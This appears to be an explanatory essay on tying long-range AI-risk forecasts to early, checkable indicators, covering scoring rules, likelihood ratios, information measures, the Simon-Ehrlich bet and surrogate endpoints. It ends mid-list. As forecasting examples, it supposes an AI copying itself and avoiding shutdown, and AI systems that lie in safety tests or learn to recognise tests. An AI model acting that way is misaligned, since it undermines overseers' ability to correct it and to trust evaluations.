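# Testing long-range forecasts early: how disputes about distant outcomes can be tied to predictions that resolve within years

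## Why do disputes about the distant future get so little feedback?

Long-range forecasters predict, usually with a probability, what will have happened several decades from now. People make such forecasts about the climate, population and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, and act on them long before anyone can know who was right. Some researchers therefore try to tie disputes about these forecasts to smaller predictions that can be checked within a few years.

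In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Eleven were specialists who worried about it and eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on questions that settle within a year or two. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates still differed more than a hundredfold, and neither side could check its forecast against the outcome.

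### Forecasts, resolution and scores

In this field, a forecast is a probability for an event described precisely enough to check. A question resolves when it is settled as yes, no or a number, by criteria fixed in advance. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, continuously for at least a million years, starting before 2100. Read literally, the collapse criterion would take a million years to confirm.

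A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, but we can check a batch of forecasts for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was under 20%. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but was much too sure of rain, and he could use these results to adjust his probabilities.

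Calibration on its own is cheap, though. Somebody who quotes the local average chance of rain every morning is calibrated and tells you nothing about today. A scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, rewards more than that. Brier's rule, in its usual modern form, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Say 80%, and if the event happens you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it doesn't, 0.64. Lower is better, and a permanent shrug of 50% earns 0.25. (Brier himself added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. His ten worked examples average 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42.)

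Brier's rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. Brier's rule is strictly proper. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q.

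The squaring matters here. Suppose someone believes 70% and considers what to report:

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which looks perfectly reasonable, her best move is to claim certainty.

Under this formula, the 20% forecast in the 2023 dispute would score 0.04 if 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, and the 0.12% forecast would score about 0.0000014. If there is a catastrophe, they would score 0.64 and 0.998. Neither forecast can be scored until the outcome is known, and someone must still be alive to do the scoring.

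### What a distant date takes away

Benjamin Tereick, then a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, addressed this difficulty in his talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*. He says that once a question resolves, organisers can pay people for accuracy, identify the accurate forecasters, and give forecasters feedback they can learn from.

A payment for accuracy is worth less to a forecaster the longer she has to wait for it. At 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in 30 years is worth 1/1.05³⁰ today, or about 23 cents. A dollar due in 2100 was worth a little over 2 cents in 2023. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), and a forecaster expects a week of reading to cut her score from 0.20 to 0.15. The week would earn her $50 on a question that resolves next month, but the equivalent of $11.57 on a 30-year question and $1.17 on the 2100 question,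 so she probably won't do the reading for either of those.

An organiser can partly fix this by investing the prize. At 5% a year, $50 grows to about $216 in 30 years, which makes up for the interest lost by waiting. But a forecaster who is already seventy may not live to collect it, some forecasters would rather have the money this year, and everyone has to trust that the fund will still exist.

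Forecasts about AI have a worse problem that no fund can fix, because nobody can collect winnings after extinction. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, makes a similar point about good outcomes. A forecaster who is paid in money should answer "no" when asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the money is worth less if the answer is yes. Under the scoring rule, if the payment has value only when the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who believes its probability is q and reports p expects (1 − q)(1 − p²). This is largest at p = 0 whatever she believes, so the person at 20% and the person at 0.12% should both report zero.

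Identifying good forecasters takes many resolved questions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has run forecasting tournaments on elections, foreign policy and economics since 2010. Tereick notes that the team that won the first two, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, consisted mostly of people who weren't subject experts, so it took scores rather than credentials to identify them. But the tournaments are only sixteen years old, so nobody has a thirty-year record from them.

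Rare events make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of some large catastrophe every year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% each year and another says 0%. Each year without a catastrophe adds 0.0004 to the first forecaster's total squared error and nothing to the second's, so the second leads until a catastrophe happens. The chance that he still leads after 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the first catastrophe comes in year fifty, the totals are 0.98 and 1.00, and the more accurate forecaster moves ahead by only 0.02. A single question distinguishes forecasters even less well. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the sceptics of 2023 will have the better score, but someone who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe also thought that outcome was 80% likely.

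*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls rapid accuracy feedback "a prerequisite for learning". The Weather Bureau's experimental forecasts covered six-hour periods, so its forecasters could make a mistake, see it and adjust many times in a season. On thirty-year questions, a forecaster has time for perhaps one such cycle in a working life. Practice on short questions is a partial substitute, but it may teach the wrong habits. Sempere gives the example of the maxim that things will change more slowly than you think, which helps a forecaster over one year but might mislead her over thirty.

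Delay also seems to change what people predict. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock suggesting that forecasters make bolder forecasts and rely more on theory when feedback comes late. The effect is clearest among "hedgehogs", his name for people who explain most things by one big idea.

### How a slow debate drifts

The claims also change over thirty years, as people interpret their wording differently. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knows of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can). Two people who agree today on "AGI by 2040" may discover in 2040 that they meant different things. How much people disagree can also depend heavily on the exact claim, as the 2023 participants' answers show. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about a broader set of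 harms from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. "AI could well go very badly" fits that near-agreement, but it also fits the worried group's side of the much wider disagreement about 2100. Without written criteria, a debater can switch between the two claims without anyone noticing.

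Forecasters also move their dates, and an honest forecaster can keep doing so indefinitely without changing her view. Suppose she thinks an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, which gives it even odds of happening within about 34 years. In 2023 she names 2057. In 2033, if the event hasn't happened and her view is the same, she names 2067. An observer who sees only the dates can't distinguish her from someone who keeps postponing a failed prophecy. A record of the yearly probability would distinguish them, but people who argue in public mostly give just the date.

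Participants also leave before distant questions resolve. Most forecasters are hobbyists, and Sempere observes that as their careers advance, the hours they spend on forecasting sites cost them more in lost income. Projects end when the person behind them moves on. Sempere gives the example of an AI progress tournament on the public forecasting site Metaculus, which included questions about 2030 but was already on his list of defunct projects in 2023.

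Fast results don't always change people's minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. But they had a result to consider, which people in disputes about the distant future usually lack.

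### Why a denial is not a counter-prediction

Both sides of a dispute have to commit to forecasts before a result can count against either one. A critic commits by making a counter-prediction, which is her own probability on a question where the criticised view also gives one. If the sceptics of 2023 had only denied that 20% was well founded, they could have believed 15%, believed 0.12%, or had no idea. Their denial would have had no Brier score, because it gave no probability to score. They could have felt vindicated if the century ended well, and said they had only questioned the reasoning if it didn't. The actual sceptics did better by giving 0.12%, which means they get a Brier score of 0.998, nearly the worst possible, if the catastrophe happens.

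A counter-prediction must also count against the opponent's view if it comes true. Suppose a critic predicts that AI companies will lose money next year, but her opponent has never said anything about their profits. She has made a forecast and may well deserve credit for it, but it isn't a counter-prediction, because her being right wouldn't count against the opponent's view. Critics of some views can never make a counter-prediction. Sempere complains about stances on AI that include eventual disaster but no view of the next few years strong enough to bet on.

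Some critics have a respectable reason for withholding a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is not always the best tool for AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, whereas with dice it comes mostly from randomness. In its example, you know that one face of a die has a star, and as far as you can tell, as many as four faces could have one. You might then put 1/6 on a star coming up, based on what you know, and 4/6 on whether one could come up. A critic could offer such a pair instead of a single forecast. This would still commit her to a prediction that, over many such dice, stars should turn up on between a sixth and two-thirds of the rolls. But Brier's rule can't grade a range, and a range from 0 to 100% rules out nothing, so it is no more testable than a denial.

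### Two ways to get feedback sooner

Karger and colleagues propose two remedies and want forecasters to use both. One is the early indicator, which Tereick calls a short-term proxy: a question that resolves within a few years and whose answer bears on the long-run claim. For example, experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which AI upends white-collar work by 2040, aiming for signs that would track the outcome closely without merely duplicating each other. Because such questions resolve soon, it is again possible to pay forecasters for accuracy and identify the better ones, and forecasters can learn from their errors. But this feedback concerns the indicator, and how much it reveals about 2040 depends on how closely the indicator and the outcome are related.

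The other remedy is intersubjective scoring, which grades forecasts against other people's forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In Reciprocal Scoring, the version that Karger and colleagues favour, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can then score a question about 2100 within days. Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. If both teams forecast 0.12%, for example, both will score very well even if that figure is far from the truth.

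## When does an early result bear on a distant claim?

An early result bears on a distant claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Consider a bystander who hasn't decided between the worried and the sceptical view of AI. She gives the worried view a 25% chance of being right and the sceptical view 75%, so her odds on the worried view are 1 to 3. Suppose the worried view implies a 60% chance of some event by 2030, and the sceptical view a 20% chance. The event is then three times as probable if the worried view is right. Statisticians call this number, 60/20 = 3, the likelihood ratio, and it is all she needs to revise her odds by Bayes' rule:

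odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If the event happens, her odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, which is 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and her odds drop to 1:6, about 14%.

Even a striking result leaves the odds unchanged if both views gave it the same probability, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. Suppose both views give a 1% chance that an AI will win a Nobel Prize by 2030, and an AI then wins one. The bystander should still be at 25%. An ordinary figure for chip sales should change her estimate more if it was three times as likely under one view as under the other.

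*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) studied how prices on the betting site Polymarket moved when smaller, related questions resolved. One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When the French authorities announced two arrests, the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Formal charges followed four days later, but the price hardly moved because traders had already expected them.

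The bystander's ratio compared two views, but a forecaster revising her own estimate of a catastrophe compares how likely the result is if the catastrophe is coming with how likely it is if it isn't. The two ratios can differ. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims, one that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both groups' median forecast was 5%, so neither could cite a yes as evidence that it had forecast better. But a yes would cut the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

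### An indicator as a diagnostic test

Tereick treats an early indicator like a medical test for a disease whose symptoms take decades to appear. Write U for the long-run outcome and C for a yes on the indicator. P(C|U) then means the probability of C on the supposition that U is coming, and this is the indicator's sensitivity. Its specificity is P(not C|not U), the probability of a no if U isn't coming. The likelihood ratios follow directly:

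ratio for a yes = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

ratio for a no = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Tereick's example of an early indicator was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was still unknown at the time. It was meant to indicate whether AI would later have superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks. If an AI won the medal in every future that led to superhuman AI, and in no other future, both rates would be 100% and the result would settle the long-run question.

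A useless question can still be perfect or nearly perfect on one of the two rates. Suppose the question is whether AI will already have those broad superhuman abilities at the early date. Assuming AI doesn't lose them again, a yes can't be a false alarm, so specificity is 100%. But sensitivity will be poor if superhuman AI arrives late, because the early answer will be no. A question about whether anyone will still be working on AI in 2030 has high sensitivity but poor specificity, because the answer is yes in nearly every future, whether or not it leads to superhuman AI. The useful questions lie between these extremes, and the best of them form what Tereick calls an efficient frontier, where nobody can raise one rate without lowering the other. Question writers can move along it by changing the wording. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to find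 informative questions, points out that joining two conditions with "and" makes a yes rarer and more informative, while "or" catches more of the relevant futures.

Two invented questions show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose a forecaster gives the long-run outcome a 1% chance:

| | Broad question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 9 | 30 |
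| Chance of a yes | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Her estimate after a yes | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| Her estimate after a no | 0.11% | 0.71% |

A yes on the strict question is much stronger evidence, but she gives it only about a 1 in 78 chance. A no lowers her probability from 1% to 0.71%. A high likelihood ratio therefore doesn't make a question good if a yes is very unlikely, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues looked for a measure that accounts for both the strength of the evidence and the chance of seeing it. A yes on the broad question still raises her probability to only 8.3%, because the outcome is so rare that most yes answers would be false alarms.

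Nobody can measure an indicator's sensitivity for an event that has never happened, so Tereick calculates it from three forecasts. These are the probability of the indicator, P(C), and the probability of the distant outcome with and without it, P(U|C) and P(U|not C). In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and if it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. Imagine 1,000 futures. The behaviour appears in 350 of them, and 28% of those, or 98, end in catastrophe. Alice expects 200 catastrophes in all, so the other 102 must fall among the 650 futures without the behaviour. Her estimate of catastrophe if the behaviour does not appear by 2030 is therefore 15.7%.

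In the same count, the behaviour appears in 98 of the 200 catastrophic futures, so sensitivity is 49%. It also appears in 252 of the 800 others, so specificity is 68.5%. A yes result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 49/31.5, or about 1.56, which would be very poor for a medical test.

### Why expected updates must balance

Alice had no freedom in choosing the 15.7%, because her other three numbers fixed it. The general rule is the law of total probability:

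P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

P(C) and P(not C) add up to 1, so we can subtract P(U) from each side and get:

P(C) × [P(U|C) − P(U)] + P(not C) × [P(U|not C) − P(U)] = 0

The terms in brackets are the changes in Alice's estimate, and they cancel when weighted by their probabilities. Her estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, and multiplying each change by its probability gives about 2.8 points in both cases. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she would have a reason to raise it today.

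The law of total probability tightly limits how likely a confident sceptic can think it is that her estimate will rise substantially. None of its terms can be negative, so P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U). Suppose she gives the catastrophe, U, a 0.1% chance, and let C be the event that her estimate reaches 1% at some point. When it does, she believes the catastrophe has a 1% chance, so P(C) × 1% can't exceed 0.1%, which means P(C) can be at most 10%. It can be that high only if her estimate falls to zero in every future where C doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a man whose estimate is one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to its ever reaching 0.1%.

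The limit is tighter on large rises than on large falls. Someone at 20% also can't expect to rise to 100% more than a fifth of the time, but she could consistently give a chance as high as 81% to falling to 2% or lower. Worried people can therefore expect to learn a lot from the next few years, while confident sceptics must expect most early indicators to leave them roughly where they are. That expectation doesn't make a sceptic stubborn, since even one who was open to every kind of evidence would have to share it. A stubborn sceptic is one who can't name any C, however unlikely, for which her P(U|C) would be much higher than her P(U).

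Dai and colleagues tested whether real forecasts balance, using 2,088 cases in which a smaller question resolved while a Polymarket price was moving. They sorted the cases into ten groups by the price just before the smaller question resolved. In every group, the average price just after was within one percentage point of the price before. These markets had a good deal of trading and resolved within months. A person giving a ten-minute conditional forecast about 2100 lacks both checks, and her numbers may well fail to balance.

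### Value of information

To compare indicators we need one number for how much a forecaster expects to learn from each. Suppose she pays a penalty of −log₁₀(p) whenever an event happens to which she gave probability p. The base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so she pays 1 if she had said 10%, 2 if she had said 1%, and nothing if she had been certain. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper like Brier's. If she reports what she believes about a yes/no question, the penalty she expects is:

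H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This quantity is the entropy, and it serves as a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when p is 0 or 100% and highest at 50%, where it is 0.301 (or exactly 1 "bit" if you take logarithms in base 2). The value of information, VOI for short, is the fall in entropy she expects from learning the answer:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

For Alice, the pieces are:

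| | Probability | Her estimate of U | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| After a yes | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| After a no | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

Her expected entropy after the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so the VOI is 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. The most she could possibly learn is whether the catastrophe will happen, which would bring her entropy to zero and so be worth 0.2173. Her question gets her 2.1% of that maximum. This sounds feeble, but Rosenberg and colleagues offer it as a relatively good question, about as informative as the top-ranked ones in their worried group. (On the same measure, the invented questions in the earlier table would reach 31% and 13%, with the broad one ahead.)

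The table also contains something odd. A yes would leave Alice less certain than she is now, because 28% is nearer to a coin toss than 20%. Has she then learned a negative amount? Dai and colleagues discuss a sharper case, a candidate whose chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% after a scandal. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, though the scandal is obviously informative. They prefer to measure each change by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the penalty she should expect to save by using her new estimate p′ in place of her old one p:

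KL = p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The divergence is never negative, and for the scandal it is 0.737 bits. For Alice it is 0.0080 bits after a yes and 0.0027 after a no. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives an average of 0.0045, the same as the average fall in entropy. Dai and colleagues prove that the two averages always agree. The fall in entropy differs from the divergence only by a fixed multiple of the change p′ − p, and that change averages zero because the expected value of p′ is p.

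When updates don't balance, the two versions give different results. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a forecaster who starts at 10%, thinks through a related question, and finds that her answers imply 13%. Molly uses the divergence version and doesn't force the numbers to agree. She argues that if considering a question changed your mind, that is a sign of how informative the question is. This argument has some merit, since people do clarify their views by working through such questions, but it mixes what you learn from the answer with what you learn from being asked. If the forecaster would end up at 13% whichever way the question resolves, she can learn nothing from the answer, yet the divergence formula still gives 0.0020, nearly half of Alice's score. Anyone ranking early indicators should therefore reconcile the forecasts first.

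Molly also imposes one rule that can't be derived from the formula, which is that an indicator must not overlap with the ultimate question in what it measures. Otherwise, an indicator such as "a catastrophe happens and so does something else" would score well but be useless.

For a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.1%, learning for certain whether it will happen is worth only 0.0034 on this scale, less than Alice expects from her one modest question. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. With logarithms, however, the larger change still counts almost nine times as much, with a divergence of 0.0015 against 0.00017. (With squared differences it would count 900 times as much.) Dividing each divergence by the most a forecaster at that starting probability could learn reverses the order, making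 the small change 4.9% of the maximum and the large one 0.8%. So when someone reports that an indicator is informative, it helps to know whether they mean the divergence itself or its share of the maximum.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to each side of a dispute and still do nothing for the dispute. The value of discrimination, or VOD, measures how much two people should expect to close the gap between them by learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues start from how much each person would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right, and vice versa. For estimates a and b on a yes/no question, adding the two gains gives:

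D(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds. VOD is D today minus the D they expect after the answer:

VOD = D now − P(C) × D after a yes − P(not C) × D after a no

The two people may also disagree about P(C), so as a compromise McCaslin and colleagues multiply the two people's odds and take the square root.

In the ideal case, which comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a worried forecaster gives 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI brings "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't (about 0.1% for the sceptic and 0.7% for the other). Almost all of their disagreement comes from how likely they think that growth is, and they will know by 2030 whether it happened. The sceptic gives it 1% and the worried forecaster 44%. Today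 their odds of extinction differ by a factor of 66, so D = 0.39 × log₁₀ 66 = 0.71. If the growth happens, they agree completely and D is zero. If it doesn't, D is about 0.005. The compromise P(C) is 8%, so the expected D is 0.92 × 0.005, which means that answering the growth question removes 99.3% of the disagreement on average.

VOD can also be negative, as when Alice is paired with a sceptic at 0.1% who agrees that the behaviour has a 35% chance of appearing but considers it irrelevant. A yes widens the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 27.9, and a no narrows it to 15.6. The expected gap stays the same because only Alice updates and her expected change is zero. But D gives extra weight to wide gaps, so it rises from 0.477 to an expected 0.483. Although the question was among the better ones for Alice, it is expected to make her disagreement with the sceptic very slightly worse.

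Two people who agree today can also come to disagree by reading the same result in opposite ways. Suppose both give the distant outcome a 10% chance and think a treaty on AI has an even chance of being signed. One takes a treaty as a sign that governments have the problem under control, and would move to 5% if it is signed and 15% if it isn't. The other takes it as a sign that something has frightened governments, and would do the reverse. They will then disagree whether or not the treaty is signed. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question like this a divergent crux. It has some use, because it exposes a difference that the two people's matching forecasts had hidden. Tereick had conjectured that reducing uncertainty and reducing disagreement were equivalent, at least in some circumstances, but reports that they aren't.

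### What an event would cause and what it would reveal

The treaty example depends on an ambiguity in all these conditional forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". A participant could read this causally and estimate how the event would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. Or she could read it evidentially and estimate the risk in a world where the event had happened, along with whatever brought it about. Judging from participants' written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them used the evidential reading. For instance, one worried participant said he would lower his estimate to perhaps 25% if humanity got through a year of economic growth above 15%. He thought such growth would require extremely capable AI, so surviving a year of it would be evidence of lower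 risk, even if the growth itself wasn't protective.

The two readings can point in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues mention AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but might also pass only because AI had become alarming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI looks alarming by 2030. A law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20% if AI looks alarming, and from 5% to 3% if it doesn't. Legislators would pass the law 80% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second.

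| | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: the risk once you learn whether the law passed | 16.2% | 7.2% |
| Causal: the risk if someone imposed or blocked the law regardless | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Even though the law reduces the risk in every situation, your risk estimate should be more than twice as high after news that it has passed as after news that it hasn't, because most of the futures in which it passes are alarming.

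The evidential reading is the right one for testing a long-run claim, because an early indicator has to correlate with the outcome but doesn't have to cause it. McCaslin and colleagues accordingly let the experts they interviewed name any event that would shift their estimates, without asking whether it would cause the outcome. But a legislator deciding how to vote needs the causal figures, and would make a bad mistake by using the evidential figures from a forecasting report.

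Two forecasters who share every belief in the example could answer 16% and 8% when asked about the risk given the law, if they interpret the question differently. A researcher who put those answers into the formula for VOD would record a disagreement that doesn't exist. To avoid this, she has to specify in the question which reading she wants.

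## What is lost when a claim is turned into a question that can be checked soon?

Someone has to think of early questions before a formula can rank them, and people who try usually run into what Karger and colleagues call the rigor-relevance trade-off, also known as the verifiability-relevance trade-off. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly and exactly are of debatable relevance. Critics of the early forecasting tournaments had much the same complaint when they dismissed the tournaments as trivial pursuits.

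A (short-term) question can become less relevant to the original claim in several ways. Chance can hide a trend over a short period, or the measure can diverge from what people care about. The wording can allow answers that nobody had in mind, and the test can stop working before the resolution date.

### Chance over a short period

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich thought that a growing population would make resources scarcer and drive up their prices. Simon thought that people would respond to high prices by using less, finding more, recycling and inventing substitutes, until prices ended up lower than before. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* describes the terms. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten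 years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. A further clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. (It went to war with Iraq less than four months later.)

All five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07, and according to Kestenbaum (2014) there was no note with it.

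Many people took the result of the Simon-Ehrlich bet as proof that resources weren't running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year window from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 windows, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst for him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as an investment. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes their simulation, in which Simon wins 37% of the time.

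It helps to see how little a ten-year price change could have shown in the first place. Suppose metal prices fall by 1% a year on average if Simon is right and rise by 1% if Ehrlich is, and in both cases also swing at random by about 20% a year. After T years the trend has moved the price by about T%. The random swings partly cancel, so they typically move it by 20% × √T. If Simon is right about the trend, his chance of winning is

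Φ(T / (20√T)) = Φ(√T / 20)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

| Length of bet | Simon wins if he is right | Simon wins if Ehrlich is right | Likelihood ratio of a Simon win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 56% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 25 years | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 100 years | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |

On these invented figures, someone who thought Simon and Ehrlich equally likely to be right should have become 56% confident in Simon after he won the bet. Even a bet lasting a century would leave plenty of doubt. Including more materials would reduce the doubt faster than adding years, because halving the yearly price swings makes ten years as informative as forty. Emmett and Grabowski therefore think Simon should have insisted on as many resources as possible instead of letting Ehrlich pick them.

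The same noise weakens the claim that Simon was merely lucky. Neighbouring windows in Kiel and colleagues' count share nine of their ten years, so the 99 windows contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38% of the time. Longer bets don't produce a clear winner either. Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich would have won 59.5% of bets over 25-year windows. Kirchner found in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that by 2024 copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980, while nickel and tin cost less.

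The answer also depends on how prices are measured. Human Progress divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers and extended the data to 2019. On this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the time. Excluding the years when the United States was at war, counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror, raises his share to 69.9%. But hourly pay has grown much faster than consumer prices since 1900, so the measure favours Simon. It tests whether workers can more easily afford metals, which is a fair reading of "abundance", but the contract did not define price that way.

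### A proxy that doesn't carry over

Ehrlich complained that metal prices were the wrong thing to measure. Meadows (1991), in a newspaper column, quotes him as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Meadows argues that governments, cartels and speculators all move prices, while physical scarcity hardly affects them until a resource is nearly exhausted. The grade of ore that miners dig up, or the capital needed to produce a ton of pure metal, would be a better measure, but those figures, unlike prices, weren't readily available in 1991.

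Medical researchers have thought hard about this problem because they often can't wait to see whether a treatment prevents deaths. They use a surrogate endpoint, something they can measure early and expect to predict the outcome that matters. After a heart attack, for example, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives.

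The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this in the late 1980s. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then assigned the patient at random to the drug or a placebo. Everyone who got encainide or flecainide had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

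Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to define it. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that this can happen when the treatment also affects survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. If suppressing the extra beats had by itself saved one CAST patient in every hundred, the drugs would have had to kill almost six in every hundred in some other way.

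In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated what a valid surrogate would need. As Weir and Taylor (2022) summarise it in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The key condition is:

risk of death, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate alone

Patients with the same number of extra heartbeats should have the same average risk of death whether or not they took the drug. The surrogate, here the number of extra beats, must also predict death, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk. The first condition is the key one, and it clearly did not hold for the drugs in CAST. If a patient's risk had depended only on her extra beats, and fewer extra beats had meant less risk, the patients on the drugs would have died less often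 than the others, but they did not.

Few surrogates can meet this standard, because a surrogate must account for the whole effect of the treatment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. Researchers therefore often settle for measuring how well a surrogate works, by comparing treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on the final outcome across many trials that recorded both. Nobody can do this for an indicator of human extinction.

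Forecasters can sometimes use an indicator that fails Prentice's condition, because they only need it to correlate with the outcome. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. But people do try to change indicators. Suppose AI systems that lie in safety tests are more likely to cause a disaster later. A developer might then train a system until it stops lying in the tests, which could make it honest or could just teach it to recognise a test. After that training, a low rate of lying might be very weak evidence that the system is safe, even if it was a good sign in systems that hadn't been trained this way.

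### When the wording parts from the meaning

Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. To resolve it, a single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate human conversation;
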